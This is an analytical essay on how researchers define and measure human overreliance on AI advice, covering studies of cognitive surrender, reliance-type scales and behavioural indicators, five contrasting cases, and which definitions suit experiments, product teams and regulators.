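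The organisation also has to specify what "more effectively" means. If speed matters as much as accuracy, a quick answer with a small error may be better than a slow answer without one. The planted mistake then has to be serious enough to outweigh the time saved.

Experiments can compare how people perform with and without AI. Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in photographed meals. One group had no AI, and another chose before seeing the AI's suggestion. Hunter and colleagues propose a trial in which about 150 medical students answer questions with or without AI, to find the questions on which students without AI do better. This would identify harm to the group, but not which students were harmed.

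### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, define cognitive surrender as "adopting AI outputs with minimal scrutiny" instead of using one's own intuition and deliberation. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person delegates a limited task, such as doing a sum with a calculator, but stays in charge of the reasoning. They accept that surrender can be rational when the AI is better at the task, so the term describes a way of thinking that may or may not lead to a mistake.

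They also distinguish surrender from automation bias, which they say focuses on specific errors of omission and commission. But automation bias originally meant the mental shortcut that leads to those errors, and surrender seems close to the same shortcut, applied to reasoning instead of instrument readings.

Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 people in total. Participants answered seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. The table shows the results of the first experiment, in which 238 people had the chatbot and 121 did not.

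| Condition | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Those with access to the chatbot were more confident (77 out of 100) than those without it (65), although about half of its answers were wrong.

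When participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed its answer 80% of the time. This overstates how often it misled them, because many would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points across all puzzles, including those on which participants didn't consult the chatbot. If the chatbot's availability made no difference on those puzzles, consulting it when it was wrong lowered accuracy by about 27 points. By the counterfactual definition, people therefore overrelied in roughly 27 of every 100 such cases.

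A 30-second time limit in the second experiment lowered accuracy but barely changed how often people followed wrong answers. In the third experiment, some participants earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. These participants rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the others rejected 20%.

Shaw and Nave conclude that money and feedback reduced surrender, but the harm from wrong advice didn't clearly shrink. Money and feedback also made people better at the puzzles without the chatbot. When the chatbot was wrong, accuracy fell from 64.2% to 45.5% among people given money and feedback, and from 42.4% to 30.7% among the others. The drop was larger in the first group, though the difference could be due to chance. People in that group may have rejected more wrong answers partly because they could more often work out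 the right answer themselves.

The scoring also departs from the definition. Across the experiments, participants followed the chatbot in 73.2% of the cases in which they consulted it and it was wrong. Shaw and Nave count all of these cases as surrender, including those in which people examined the explanation and found it convincing, but they don't count cases in which people copied a right answer without reading the explanation. In another 19.7% of cases, participants rejected the wrong answer and found the right one. Shaw and Nave call this offloading, although these participants solved the puzzle themselves instead of delegating it. Marcoccia and colleagues add that the experiments didn't measure whether people would decline to answer, so the results can't show whether the chatbot made people less willing to admit that they didn't know.

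Scrutiny is hard to measure directly. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a study of software engineering students, found evidence of students surrendering their judgment only in open-ended answers and focus groups, not in responses to fixed-choice survey questions.

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of overreliance in recorded clicks, scrolling and typing. They asked 77 people to answer a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip using a model that gave some false information. People who overrelied less tended to read the task carefully first and edit text after pasting it. Those who overrelied more often copied whole sections and kept returning to the model's answers. Some hesitated and asked the model follow-up questions, then accepted the false information.

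Liu and colleagues argue that final results can't distinguish rational reliance from blind compliance. But they measured overreliance by how much planted falsehoods affected participants' final answers, so the behaviours they identified predict overreliance in the usual sense. Someone who pastes a whole paragraph may still have good reason to trust it.

### Types of reliance

Hossain and Nawmi (2026), in *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, treat reliance as a set of different behaviours instead of a single quantity. Their Generative AI Reliance Types Scale asks students how far they agree with 20 statements and gives them a score for each of four types:

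- Strategic reliance is planned use combined with critical evaluation of the output.
- Instrumental reliance is handing over limited tasks such as rephrasing, while keeping the main intellectual work.
- Dialogic reliance is developing ideas through a back-and-forth conversation with the AI.
- Dependent reliance is handing over most of the work, including the ideas and the argument.

The types differ in how much work students delegate and how much control they keep over the thinking. Measuring only how much students use a chatbot could miss these differences. A student who spends two hours arguing with a chatbot about her thesis uses it more than one who has it write his essay in a minute, but she may do far more of the thinking.

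Hossain and Nawmi tested the scale on 382 undergraduates at an American university. 131 students scored highest on strategic reliance, 118 on instrumental, 116 on dialogic and only 17 on dependent. These counts don't establish that dependent reliance is rare, because students reported their own behaviour and some may have been reluctant to admit that AI did most of their work. A student could also score high on dependent reliance and even higher on another type.

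The scale has no cut-off for deciding that someone relies too much on AI. Its results also can't show which type produces worse essays, because the researchers compared scores with the benefits students reported from AI and didn't assess their writing. A teacher could use the scale to see how a class uses AI, but not to decide whether a student should have accepted a particular paragraph.

### Overreliance and dependence

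Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish overreliance, which is a failure of judgement in one instance, from overdependence, which is a pattern of using AI in place of one's own judgement and learning. Either can occur without the other. Someone who uses a chatbot once a year and copies a wrong figure from it into his tax return has overrelied on it without being overdependent. A manager who has a chatbot write every email may become unable to write a difficult one herself, even if every draft she accepts is good.

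Hossain and Nawmi distinguish dependent reliance, a way of working, from AI dependence in the psychological sense, which can include emotional dependence and loss of control. For example, a student might have AI write all his essays because he finds them boring, without feeling any attachment to it.

Researchers can detect overreliance with one planted mistake, but to detect dependence they need to follow people over time or see how those people manage without AI. Hunter and colleagues use "dependence" in their title, but their drills test how people respond to single mistakes.

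*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) comes closer to measuring a lasting effect. It links generative AI to less time spent on maths problems and a decline in how much students retained, which it interprets as cognitive surrender. The decline is concerning even if every AI answer was right. But students might have retained less because they practised less, so the result doesn't show how carefully they read the answers.

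Depending on a tool can be harmless. People who use calculators may become slower at mental arithmetic, but Ibrahim and colleagues note that calculators are highly reliable and replace only a narrow skill. Ibrahim and colleagues worry more about language models because these can replace writing and critical thinking, which support many other abilities, including the ability to evaluate a model's output. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) notes that software teams may deliberately trade understanding for speed, but their loss of understanding can still build up unnoticed, partly because surrender can make people feel that they understand more than they do.

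### Five cases

The definitions that apply to single decisions can give opposite verdicts:

- **Train:** A traveller asks a chatbot when the last train leaves. She knows that it is often out of date and that the railway's website would take a minute to check, but she accepts the answer without thinking. The answer is right and she catches the train.
- **Bird:** A volunteer labels photographs for a bird survey. She knows that she is right 60% of the time and the AI 99%. She studies a photograph, disagrees with the AI, and follows its answer because of its record. This time she was right and the AI was wrong.
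- **Paint:** A homeowner needs ten litres of paint and would have guessed five. A chatbot tells him nine. He goes through its calculation, misses a mistake and buys nine.
- **Leaflet:** The receptionist deletes the false claim about parking but prints the false claim about vaccination in pregnancy.
- **Job:** The bookkeeper resigns on a chatbot's advice without considering alternatives. A year later she is happy with her decision.

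The table shows whether each person overrelied, or in the last column, surrendered.

| Case | Usual definition | Outcome | Counterfactual | Strategy-graded | Surrender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Train | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bird | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Paint | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Leaflet | Yes, on one claim | Yes | Depends on what she would have written | Depends on what she knew about the chatbot | In part |
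| Job | No clear verdict | No | Unknown | No clear verdict | Probably |

The outcome definition agrees with the usual one wherever there is a right answer, because people who ask factual questions generally want right answers. Only in the job case, which has no right answer, does it classify a case that the usual one can't. The last two columns would differ if the traveller had good reason to trust the chatbot more than any other source. Accepting its answer without thinking would still be surrender, but it would be appropriate by the strategy-graded standard.

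The volunteer didn't surrender, because she thought about the photograph and had a reason to defer. Under Shaw and Nave's scoring, she would still count as surrendering because she followed a wrong answer.

### Luck, missing comparisons and efficient work

Under the outcome definition, the volunteer counts as overreliant because of bad luck, while the careless traveller does not. The definition's defenders can reply that luck matters much less across many people. Suppose the chatbot is wrong about 10% of train times, always giving a time that is too late. If 1,000 travellers accept its answers unchecked, about 100 will miss their trains, so the problem will show up in the results even though this traveller came to no harm. This reply supports using the definition to compare groups, but not to blame the volunteer. It also works badly for rare disasters, because a mistake that ruins one decision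 in 10,000 would probably not appear in a trial with 500 decisions.

To apply the counterfactual definition, researchers need to know how the person would have done alone. They can ask for an answer before showing the advice or use a control group, and either is often enough to measure the average effect. Lost skills are harder to account for. A programmer who can no longer recognise a mistake in an agent's code wouldn't do better alone, so accepting the mistake doesn't count as overreliance under this definition. Researchers could instead compare her with her earlier self or a competent colleague, but then they would no longer be comparing her with the person who made the decision.

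Definitions based on process can classify efficient work as overreliance. A cook who has a reliable chatbot convert 40 measurements and doesn't check them may have surrendered, but checking could waste an hour. Shaw and Nave can reply that surrender isn't always a mistake. A stronger reply is that people largely control how carefully they check, but not their luck. A process definition could also count too little scrutiny as overreliance only when checking would have been worth the effort. The traveller would then still have overrelied on the AI, but the cook wouldn't have. Researchers couldn't apply this definition using records of behaviour alone, because they would also need to estimate how often the AI errs and how much harm its errors cause.

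### Definitions for experiments, products and regulation

The counterfactual definition suits an experiment because it isolates the harm that AI advice causes. From Shaw and Nave's control group, one can estimate that wrong advice turned far fewer right answers into wrong ones than the 80% figure implies.

The outcome definition is more useful to a product team, which usually needs to know whether users achieve what they came for. The team can randomly assign users to two versions of a product and compare how often they succeed, which reduces the effect of luck on the comparison. When users come for advice, the team would have to follow up weeks later to ask how it turned out.

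A good reliance score can't replace a comparison of people's accuracy with and without the system. Fok and Weld imagine an AI system that is right only 10% of the time but lets people verify its answers perfectly. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone would be right 82% of the time with it. Their reliance would be almost perfect by the usual definition, even though the system would barely help them.

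A regulator has to set duties before bad outcomes occur, and it will rarely know how each overseer would have decided without the AI. The best definition for regulators is therefore a process definition that counts people as overrelying only when they skip checks worth making. Under a rule based on this definition, an employer that uses AI to screen job applicants would have to give recruiters the original applications and enough time to read them, but wouldn't have to make anyone check the formatting of a summary.

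Reliance drills could help the regulator see whether the checks work. One recruiter who misses a planted mistake may have been unlucky or may not have known better. If most of an employer's recruiters miss a mistake they could have caught by reading the applications, the regulator has good reason to ask whether they read them.
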